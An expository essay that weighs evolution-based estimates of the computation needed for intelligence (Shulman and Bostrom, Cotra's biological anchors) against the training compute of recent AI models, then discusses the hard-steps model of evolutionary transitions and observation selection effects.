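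Another result from the same month gives some idea of how much effort it takes to follow such an invention. In 1999 two computer scientists formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that the worst cases of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT with n variables take at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October OpenAI released an AI refutation with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. The algorithm was therefore probably invented independently.

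People then posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow (October 2026) in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. They had a complete argument to work from, so they could look for steps to shorten or replace.

The 27 years that the hypothesis had stood are a poor guide to how hard it was to refute, as with the wait for citrate use in Lenski's bacteria. Many researchers had used the hypothesis as an assumption in their own work, and probably few spent much of that time trying to refute it. It would therefore be misleading to compare those few days with the 27 years, which would give a cost ratio well below one in a thousand.

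## Estimating the difficulty of intelligence from the work evolution did

Evolution took billions of years to produce human intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argue that if a blind process could produce intelligence, human engineers can too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks instead looked at which stages took longest and concluded that perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence and reasoning is comparatively easy.

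### If evolution could do it

Moravec compared AI with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people managed it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the argument two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

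Few scientists would dispute the first premise. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the second into smaller steps:

- If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not very hard for evolution.
- If it was not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
- If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

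The middle step depends on how good engineers are, and evolution provides no evidence about that. Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone with enough faith in engineers doesn't need the argument, since very clever engineers might solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution. The step before it is subject to an observation selection effect, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

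An existence proof also doesn't show how much work it would take to reproduce a solution. But engineers have more information than the potter who had only heard of a glaze, because they can examine a working brain, and artificial neural networks borrow loosely from real ones.

Shulman and Bostrom also describe a version of the argument that relies less on ingenuity. If computers become fast enough, engineers could run evolution again, with programs in place of animals. Whether this is realistic depends on how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's work.

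### Which stages took longest

Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, used the history of life to argue that AI researchers were working on the wrong problem. Most of them were writing programs that manipulated symbols. He built robots that started from sensing and acting. The last column below is calculated from his dates:

| Event | Years ago | Share of life's history since then |
|---|---|---|
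| First single cells | 3.5 billion | 100% |
| First fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 16% |
| First mammals | 250 million | 7% |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 0.5% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 0.07% |
| Agriculture | 19,000 | 0.0005% |
| Writing | under 5,000 | 0.0001% |

Some of these dates are inaccurate (agriculture is closer to 12,000 years old), but the pattern is clear enough. Brooks inferred that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He defined that essence as the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

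The inference treats time as a measure of difficulty, which can be badly misleading. In the citrate experiments, bacteria evolved the same ability in weeks or in decades depending on what selection favoured. The table raises another problem, because about 84 per cent of the time had passed before the first vertebrates appeared. By Brooks's reasoning, the hardest part of building an intelligent machine should therefore be whatever single cells were evolving for three billion years, such as ways to obtain energy. Engineers can avoid that problem by running the machine on mains electricity.

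The last rows also differ because writing and expert knowledge spread by people copying one another. We can therefore learn about culture from their speed, but hardly anything about how long genetic evolution would have needed.

Brooks also considered whether progress sped up because evolution had arrived at symbols. If so, AI researchers could skip the slow early stages and begin with symbols too. The timeline fits both this reading and his own, but he rejected this one because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his robots.

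His ranking has held up rather well. Moravec shared it, and wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was easier to give a computer an adult's performance on intelligence tests than a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The two lessons are compatible, because reasoning can be easier than walking while both are achievable. AI models now prove famous conjectures, while *Natural Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the physics of computation in living things, predicts that the shortage of training data will be worse for robots and self-driving cars than for language models.

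Brooks's advice about where to start has fared worse. Language models learned to reason from text without first learning to move around. They could do this because people with bodies had already written the text.

### Replaying a billion years

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing needed to run evolution again by counting neurons. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, insects would have 10^24 neurons in total. They multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans add little to the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

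The next input is the computing needed to simulate one neuron in real time. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which realistically simulates the neuron's electrical behaviour, takes 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments adds three or four orders of magnitude. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units might need two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple model, which could be as little as 1 FLOP per second for each neuron.

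Finally, replaying a billion years in one year means running everything 10^9 times faster than real time. The required rate is

10^25 neurons × FLOP per second per neuron × 10^9.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP per second per neuron | Rate for a one-year replay (FLOP per second) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups treated as units | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
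| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 12 billion | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a thousand times too low. To get 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to take only a thousandth of a FLOP per second.

The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 FLOP per second, and computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude, reaching about 10^31, almost exactly their stated minimum. Reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years.

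The required rate depends on how long the replay takes, but the total in the last column stays the same. A ten-year replay would need a tenth of the rate of a one-year replay, for ten times as long.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Eight years later, Ajeya Cotra estimated the total directly for Open Philanthropy, which funds research. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), tried to forecast when developers could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It used six hypotheses about how much computing the training would take. Three of them are based on scaling up the neural networks of 2020 to about the computing power of a human brain, and their median estimates range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

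The evolution anchor is her highest estimate. She reasoned that the earliest nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the number of animals she used nematodes, tiny worms with very few neurons, and took 10^21 as a typical population. If each worm's nervous system does the equivalent of 10,000 FLOP per second, then

10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^25 FLOP per second,

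10^25 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

By her figures, all 7 billion people alive today together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms. She left humans out because there were far fewer of them for nearly all of history.

Her total is close to the corrected minimum from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, 3 × 10^41, but this is partly a coincidence, because they attributed nearly all the neurons to insects and she attributed the computing to worms. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so her figure for each worm implies about 33 FLOP per second per neuron. At that rate, 10^25 neurons would perform 10^43 FLOP over a billion years, a hundred times her total.

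Both estimates also assume that nervous systems are the right thing to count. *Natural Intelligence* instead counts each chemical bond made or broken in a living thing as an operation. By that measure, life processes far more information than all the digital computers on Earth, and most of this processing happens in organisms without neurons.

### Adding a world for the animals to live in

Neurons need something to respond to. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a replay of evolution would therefore have to simulate the animals' surroundings too, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board. He could not say how detailed that simulation would need to be. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, while one supercomputer planned for simulating only the atmosphere would provide 6 × 10^16.

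Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation such machines would add in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 mentorship programme. Running Minecraft for as long as animals have had neurons would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and an existing simulation of the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, both of which are negligible compared with 10^41.

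But one Minecraft world is too small for 10^21 worms. If we allow as much computing for the environment as for the nervous systems, each square metre of the Earth's surface gets a generous 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, but that is only 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm. If every worm needed as much computing as a Minecraft world, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

Other estimates that Ahuja and Schmidt collected are higher still. One blogger proposed simulating every atom in 10^10 people, then multiplying by a million to cover other living things and the environment. At 1 FLOP per second per atom, which is probably much too low, this comes to 10^60 FLOP. Ege Erdil started from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. He deducted heavily for inefficiency and for energy that plays no part in evolution, and arrived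 at 10^45 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that intelligence needs a realistic world. They think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Language models are some evidence for this, since their training environment is mostly text, which takes almost no computing to supply.

### Work that engineers can skip

Shulman and Bostrom list many of the reasons to lower the estimates. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that kept evolving. Selection often worked against larger brains because they use more energy and take longer to mature. The same lethal mutations also kept recurring in each generation. Engineers can avoid all of these problems, and they can set tests that get harder in small steps, so that every partial improvement counts.

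They can skip whole stages too. A computer runs on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell.

Most of the worms in Cotra's sum weren't our ancestors either, and nothing their nervous systems did improved ours. But leaving them all out would go too far, because an engineer replaying evolution would not know in advance which lineages would produce intelligence.

A more basic reason to expect that much less computation would be enough is that an animal's nervous system works throughout its life, but natural selection responds only to how many offspring the animal leaves. Worden estimated that evolution could have put at most about 10 million bits of design into the brain. If so, Cotra's total comes to 10^34 FLOP per bit. Even if his limit is a thousand times too low, the figure is 10^31. Nearly all of that computation helped animals find food and escape predators,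 and only a minute part tested new brain designs. A language model in training gets a graded correction after every token.

No one knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With a saving of 5, the smallest total in the table above falls to 3 × 10^36 FLOP, which is still far too much to run. With 25, it falls to 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which the K computer could have run in about three seconds. An estimate this uncertain can't support a forecast, so Shulman and Bostrom fall back on the general argument that intelligence can't be too hard if evolution found it.

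### Whether training an AI resembles evolution

By Cotra's figures, evolution did 10^17 times as much computation as a person's brain does in 30 years of learning. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second does 10^24 FLOP in that time, which is about 10^9 seconds. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) argues from this imbalance that AI researchers should invest more in algorithms that evolve their designs.

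The AI researcher Steven Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), which compares training a model to what a person learns between birth and adulthood. Evolution then corresponds to researchers designing the learning algorithm, which they do without simulating evolution. Cotra had included this lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP but gave it a weight of 5 per cent, half that of the evolution anchor. A computation of that size cost about $10 million in 2019.

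Byrnes's comparison seems better for a model's final training run, because the run starts with a design that somebody has already found, just as a newborn starts with a brain that evolution designed. The comparison leaves open how much searching researchers have to do to find that design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise his objection, progress comes from new kinds of algorithm, so we can learn little about the algorithm that will eventually succeed from the computing that today's kind needs. No amount of computing would have turned ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, into GPT-3. Carl Shulman and others replied that researchers usually find the algorithms suited to a given amount of computing soon after it becomes available, so hardware determines how fast AI advances.

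According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page that summarises the debate, Yudkowsky reluctantly placed a biological estimate somewhere between evolution, where blind chance eventually finds good things, and a human childhood, where a good learner gets as much as it can from limited data. That range spans 17 orders of magnitude, from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP.

### What recent models needed

Anthropic has since reported that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a forum post, this figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). The largest models may be exceptions, as one reply to the post supposes that they took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

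These models used around a hundred times as much computation as a human childhood and 10^15 times less than Cotra's estimate for evolution. They fall inside Yudkowsky's range, very close to the childhood end.

So developers needed far less computation than evolution used to produce models that write large programs and prove hard theorems. Anyone who expected such abilities to require 10^41 FLOP estimated far too high. The anchor is still valid as an upper limit, but it was so loose that it ruled out almost nothing.

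Part of the 10^15-fold gap comes from how the anchor is defined, so the gap doesn't show that engineers search 10^15 times more efficiently than natural selection. Cotra was estimating how much compute training would take with the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since then, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as 7 × 10^28 would have in 2020, which reduces the gap to about 12 orders of magnitude.

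The figure also covers only each model's final training run. It omits experiments, abandoned runs and the earlier models that developers learned from. Even if these took a hundred times as much computing as the final run, they would account for only two more orders of magnitude.

A much bigger omission is the computation that went into producing the text the models learn from in pretraining. Roughly 10^11 people have been born, and at 10^24 FLOP each, their thinking comes to about 10^35 FLOP. This overstates what went into the text, since most people wrote nothing and many died young. But those who wrote used brains produced by evolution, so a full account of where the models' knowledge came from would also have to include evolution's 10^41 FLOP.

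The fraction 10^26/10^41 is therefore closer to a comparison of copying with invention than to a comparison of two inventors. Even so, it is rough, because the models have gone beyond their sources in some fields and still can't do everything a person can. It does suggest that an engineer who can learn from existing minds needs only a minute fraction of the computing that went into producing those minds. Nobody knows how much computing engineers would need without any human text to learn from, since nobody has built a generally capable model that way.

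### How the wider forecast fared

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast, which put human-level AI around the 2050s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls her framework the most mechanistically rigorous approach. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote about the forecast when it was new, now thinks her central date is about twenty years too late.

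Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that most of Cotra's assumptions held up. Cotra came close on how fast spending would grow and computing would get cheaper. Her large error was in algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, largely on the basis of one study of image recognition, but later data put the gain at about 200 per cent. She had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of her model.

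Small differences in annual growth greatly change how long such large increases take. Her assumptions, together with those of a later version of the model, implied that effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year. An increase of 12 orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one. When another analyst put the newer numbers into the later version, its estimate moved to 2030.

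The biological anchors contributed little to the error. Alexander notes that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, would barely have changed the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The review of the field describes another model, Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", which uses no biological figures and gave a median of around 2033 as of March 2026.

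Alexander is also fair to Yudkowsky. The entirely new kind of algorithm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, but his bet that AI would arrive before the 2050s now looks sound.

Algorithms may now be improving faster still. Kaplan writes that they have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in models' abilities. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text from the company's own code. The models' average prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A forecast based on a fixed amount of computation, whether evolution's or a child's, quickly becomes outdated when the amount each FLOP can achieve changes this fast.

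### A protein worth 500 million years

Some researchers have made the opposite conversion, from an AI system's output into years of evolution. ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, learned from billions of protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2025), Hayes, Rao and colleagues used it to design a new fluorescent protein, similar in function to the ones that make some jellyfish and corals glow.

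Their protein is a chain of 229 amino acids and differs from the closest known fluorescent protein at 96 positions, or 42 per cent. The researchers compared this difference with those between natural fluorescent proteins from animals whose lineages split at roughly known dates. They estimated that natural evolution would take more than 500 million years to produce a difference as large.

The conversion measures distance, which is a poor guide to how much searching was necessary. A gene in a coral can accumulate harmless changes for 500 million years without working any better. Ninety-six changes in that time is about one every five million years, and most of them may have persisted only because selection didn't remove them.

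The rate also varies widely between proteins. Histone H4, which helps package DNA, differs at only 2 of its 102 positions between cows and peas, whose lineages separated well over a billion years ago. At that rate, a difference of 42 per cent would take more than 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. The headline figure for an equally novel histone would therefore have been at least 40 times as large.

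We also can't convert the years into a comparable amount of computing. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP per second, 500 million years comes to more than 10^41 FLOP, but that total counts the neural activity of worms, which did nothing to help corals evolve fluorescence. Dividing it by the roughly 10^24 FLOP used to train the largest version of ESM3 would therefore be meaningless.

A better measure is how much the model raised the chance that a design works. In *Local fitness landscape of the green fluorescent protein* (2016), Sarkisyan and colleagues tested thousands of random variants of a jellyfish's fluorescent protein. Half of those with four changes did not glow. If every further four changes halved the chance, about one in 17 million variants with 96 random changes would glow. The true chance is probably much lower, because harmful changes tend to do more damage together than they would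 separately.

Hayes and colleagues needed to test only two small batches of designs in the laboratory. The first contained a faint protein that was already far from any known one, and the model used it as the starting point for the second batch, which contained the bright one. By this measure, ESM3 replaced at least millions of blind trials because it had learned from natural proteins that had already survived natural selection.

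## Whether evolution's timing shows difficulty or luck

The computing estimates in the previous section are for the work evolution did on one planet. An engineer could use them as the amount of computing needed to produce intelligence only if that much work would usually succeed. If intelligence evolves on just one life-bearing planet in a billion, a single replay of Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce it.

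Intelligence evolved on Earth, but we can't infer from this how likely it was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities: human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life, or on only one in 10^1000 of them. Either way, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers exist.

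Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with sonar. Intelligent beings could have evolved on a planet without bats, dolphins or any other animal that uses sonar, so finding sonar here is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. But they would find intelligence on their own planet however hard it is to evolve, because they had to evolve there themselves.

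### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. The self-indication assumption is that your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and later learn that its number is between 1 and 10.

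| | Self-sampling only | With self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Before you learn the number | Even odds | 100 to 1 for tails |
| After you learn the number | 100 to 1 for heads | Even odds |

With self-sampling alone, waking up is no evidence of how the coin landed, because everyone in the reference class wakes up either way. A low room number is strong evidence for heads, since everyone has one after heads but only 1 per cent do after tails. With self-indication, you start out favouring tails because tails creates 100 times as many people, and finding a low room number then cancels that preference.

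If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is therefore no evidence about how often intelligence evolves. Under the self-indication assumption, it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because the easy hypothesis implies about 10^1000 times as many observers like us. Even evidence favouring the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one would barely weaken that conclusion.

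The self-indication assumption doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, though. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would arise as late in a planet's life as ours did. If it were also very common, aliens might have settled Earth before we evolved.

Both assumptions have awkward consequences. Anyone who accepts self-indication and gives any chance to an infinite universe full of observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Self-sampling gives different answers for different reference classes, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Research on the timing of evolution mostly leaves out self-indication, which would nearly settle the question before any fossil evidence was considered.

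### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligent life is rare. Intelligence took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, and according to current estimates the brightening Sun will make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion years. The time intelligence took to appear is surprisingly close to the total time available, given that the first depends on biology and the second on the physics of stars.

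Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligence typically takes to evolve. If it took much less time than a star's lifetime, we should have appeared early in the Sun's. If it took about as long, the match we see between the two times would be a coincidence. Carter chose the third possibility, that it typically takes far longer. Most planets would then never produce intelligence, but the few that did would have to do so within their star's lifetime, so their inhabitants would see the same match that we do.

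He assumes that the typical time could have been almost anything and that nothing on Earth held evolution back until late in the planet's life. Critics have since questioned both assumptions.

### Why hard steps look alike

Carter's model shows what we can and can't infer from the dates of evolutionary transitions. The model assumes that intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order. Once step i becomes possible, it happens at a constant rate λi, so its average wait is 1/λi. A step is hard if this wait is much longer than T, how long the planet stays habitable.

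The probability density for a wait of length t is λe^(−λt). On a planet that completes every step in time, t is less than T, so λt is tiny and e^(−λt) is almost exactly 1. *Great filter hard step math explained intuitively* describes this as "zooming in" on the early part of a very long exponential curve. The density for a whole timetable of steps is then

λ1 × λ2 × … × λn,

provided that the waits add up to less than T. This is the same for every possible timetable. The rates therefore determine how many planets succeed, but not when the steps happen on those that do. Integrating over all the timetables gives the chance of success, which is λ1λ2…λn × T^n/n!.

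The dates on successful planets are thus distributed like n dates picked at random from the window and put in order. They divide it into n + 1 gaps, counting the time before the first step and after the last. All the gaps have the same average length. (To see why, place n + 1 random points on a circle and cut it at one of them.) Each gap averages T/(n + 1), so the kth step is expected at

kT/(n + 1).

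Here is an example with four steps and a window of five billion years:

| Step | Average wait with unlimited time | Average date on successful planets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 billion years | 1 billion years |
| 2 | 500 billion years | 2 billion years |
| 3 | 5 trillion years | 3 billion years |
| 4 | 50 trillion years | 4 billion years |

Only about one planet in 240 billion completes all four steps. On those planets, the fourth step takes no longer on average than the first, even though it is a thousand times harder. If the fourth step were another million times harder, successful planets would be a million times rarer, but they would still complete it after about four billion years.

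The economist Robin Hanson makes the same point with locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks in a row by trying random codes. The locks have from one to five dials, so the average times rise from 36 seconds to 100 hours. About one person in 10,000 succeeds, and we hear only from those who do. Typical times for a person who succeeds are 18 seconds, 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 17 minutes and 19 minutes. We can tell that the first two locks were easy, but not which of the others takes 1, 10 or 100 hours on average.

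### Counting the steps

The dates can help estimate how many hard steps there were, because the time left after the last of n steps should average T/(n + 1), where T is the total time Earth is habitable. Carter thought Earth had billions of years left and estimated one or two steps. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives best estimates of between three and six, based on about a billion years left.

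They also give a rough upper limit on the number of hard steps. The chance that at least a fifth of the window remains after n hard steps is 0.8^n, which is 21 per cent for seven steps but only about one in 70,000 for fifty. So the selection effect can't be masking hundreds of hard steps spread over Earth's history. It is also unlikely that two hard steps fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The chance of that is below 1 per cent if there were no more than seven steps in total.

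But timing can't reveal every kind of luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, that few designs can develop into human-level intelligence, and that whichever design comes first keeps out the others. Very few planets would then produce human-level intelligence, but the timing of evolution on those planets would look ordinary.

If catastrophes can undo an evolutionary step, planets that complete every step will tend to be those that passed quickly through the vulnerable stages. The steps can then bunch together in time, and *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* suggests that earlier estimates of their number may be too low.

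### How rare, and how much comes from the starting assumptions

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) fixed the number of evolutionary steps and estimated how long each would take on average. Their candidate steps were the origin of life, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants), sexual reproduction and intelligence.

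They began with very broad priors, meaning the probabilities they assigned before considering the dates. The average wait for each step was equally likely to fall within any power of ten from about 10^−5 years, roughly the time a fast bacterium takes to divide, to 10^19 years. They then updated these probabilities on the dates, correcting for the selection effect. The table shows the probability they gave to two statements about a planet like Earth, before and after using the dates:

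| Steps in the model | Chance of intelligence exceeds 1% | Chance of intelligence exceeds 1 in 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 94% → 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 84% → 30% |
| All four | 18% → 0.03% | 71% → 11% |

There are very roughly 10^24 stars in the observable universe, so with all four steps we are probably alone in it.

The dates are strong evidence against very short average waits, since a step that took a billion years probably doesn't take a million on average. But they don't distinguish an average wait of 10^12 years from one of 10^19, because both produce the same dates on planets where intelligence evolves. The estimated rarity of intelligence therefore depends heavily on the upper limit of the prior, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit is arbitrary.

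They calculate how low the limit would have to be to change the result. In the three-step model, a limit of 40 billion years per step gives a 10 per cent probability that intelligence has more than a one-in-ten chance of evolving on a planet like Earth. Raising that probability to 50 per cent requires a limit of about 6 billion years, barely longer than the window. They consider such limits unreasonable, because a step might require a rare combination of changes that are useless separately.

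Better dates would help less than expected. Even three-billion-year-old eukaryote fossils would not rule out an average wait of more than a trillion years. Finding a second, independent origin of life would be far more informative, because the selection effect guarantees only one origin.

In the model, the chance of completing n hard steps grows as T^n, where T is the time available. A typical red dwarf lasts about 200 times as long as Earth's window, so with only two steps, an equally suitable planet around one would be 40,000 times as likely as Earth to produce intelligence. If we are typical observers, we should expect to live near a red dwarf unless planets there are much worse for complex life, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that they are.

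### Waiting for oxygen

Carter could not think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) reply in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that geology provides several. For example, the air contained almost no oxygen for about the first half of Earth's history, and oxygen probably reached levels like today's only about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of that history had passed.

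Judging from the highest settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and open fires need about 88 per cent. So humans could not have lived on Earth for most of its history, even if they evolve easily. Mills and colleagues propose that there may be no hard steps, and that each transition followed once the environment allowed it.

They also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once, since evidence of other origins may have disappeared. For example, the ancestors of algae and plants acquired photosynthesis over a billion years ago by taking in a photosynthetic bacterium. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium only about 100 million years ago, and biologists know of just three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If a similar group had died out a billion years ago, we would probably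 not know it had existed.

The first success can also prevent a second, because newcomers may be unable to compete with a group already established in the same way of life. Photosynthesis even destroyed the oxygen-free atmosphere in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their evidence explains why some steps could not have happened sooner, but it doesn't show whether those steps happen reliably once conditions are right. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to be likely. They suggest that oxygen was bound to build up once photosynthesis began releasing it, though perhaps not quickly enough on every planet.

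By contrast, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a model in which complex land animals and intelligence had to wait for oxygen. It still assigned over 60 per cent of the probability to rates that give intelligence less than a one-in-10^12 chance of arising. This supports rarity less than the figure suggests, because the test used the same kind of broad prior and the dates again could not rule out extremely long waits.

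### Whether the spacing is a coincidence

Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that any single transition might have waited for the environment, but objects that the gaps between transitions are similar to one another and to the time Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts this, whereas without hard steps it seems a remarkable coincidence. He also argues that if intelligent life were common, something else would have to explain why we see no sign of it. Mills and colleagues point out that astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the possibilities.

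The spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Under the model, the gaps are equal only on average, and random dates usually leave very unequal ones. The five most popular candidates, which run from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, have four gaps between them, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. With random dates, four gaps would be that similar at most about one time in ten. Researchers have also used even spacing to choose candidates, so the pattern may partly reflect their choices.

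Watson combines the two accounts. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen appeared roughly half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and eukaryotes took over a billion years to diversify and help transform the planet. If such delays add up to Δ, only T − Δ remains for random waiting, and the last step is expected at

(nT + Δ)/(n + 1).

With a window of 5.7 billion years and delays of 1.5 billion years, the best estimate of the number of hard steps falls from four to two or three. Watson counts human intelligence as one of them because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the past 500 million years. His candidates for the earlier steps are photosynthesis and the origin of eukaryotes.

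Telescopes may eventually help settle the dispute. If Watson is right, almost no planets will have oxygen-rich air produced by living things, but if Mills and colleagues are right, such air will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Because oxygen can also build up without life, astronomers would also look for gases such as methane that oxygen normally destroys.

### A new way of searching

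Eukaryotes probably arose when a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, another kind of single-celled organism. In *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (2025), Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues argue that this happened when evolution's existing way of searching for new proteins had reached its limit.

One study compared average gene and protein lengths in 6,519 species. In bacteria and archaea, longer genes mean longer proteins, with three letters of DNA for each amino acid. Once the average gene length passes about 1,500 letters, the average protein length levels off at about 500 amino acids. Genes continue to lengthen, but almost all the additional DNA is noncoding, meaning it doesn't specify any part of a protein.

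Muro and colleagues infer that useful longer proteins had become too hard for evolution to find. Noncoding DNA helps control how cells use their genes and lets one gene produce several proteins, so evolution could search among new combinations of existing parts instead of ever longer sequences.

In the model, average gene length starts at 554 letters and grows exponentially, passing 1,500 about 2.6 billion years ago. That date falls within the range of genetic estimates for the origin of eukaryotes, although the oldest generally accepted eukaryote fossils are only about 1.65 billion years old.

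Their measure of search difficulty is less convincing. They divide the time since the common ancestor of all life by average gene length, and the result peaks when that length is about 1,500 letters. But elapsed time divided by any exponentially growing length peaks when the length reaches about 2.7 times its starting value, which is about 1,500 letters for a starting length of 554. The peak therefore follows from the growth formula and doesn't measure how many proteins evolution had to try. The change in the relation between genes and proteins is better evidence, though it comes from living species.

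If genes lengthen steadily on other planets too, part of the wait for eukaryotes was predictable, as Mills and colleagues would expect. It would still be unclear how likely two cells were to form a partnership once the limit was reached.

### Intelligence that evolved more than once

The selection effect guarantees that we find intelligence among our own ancestors, but not in other lineages. Clever animals in those lineages are therefore better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves.

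Octopuses use tools and have good memories. Their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may rival the great apes in some abilities.

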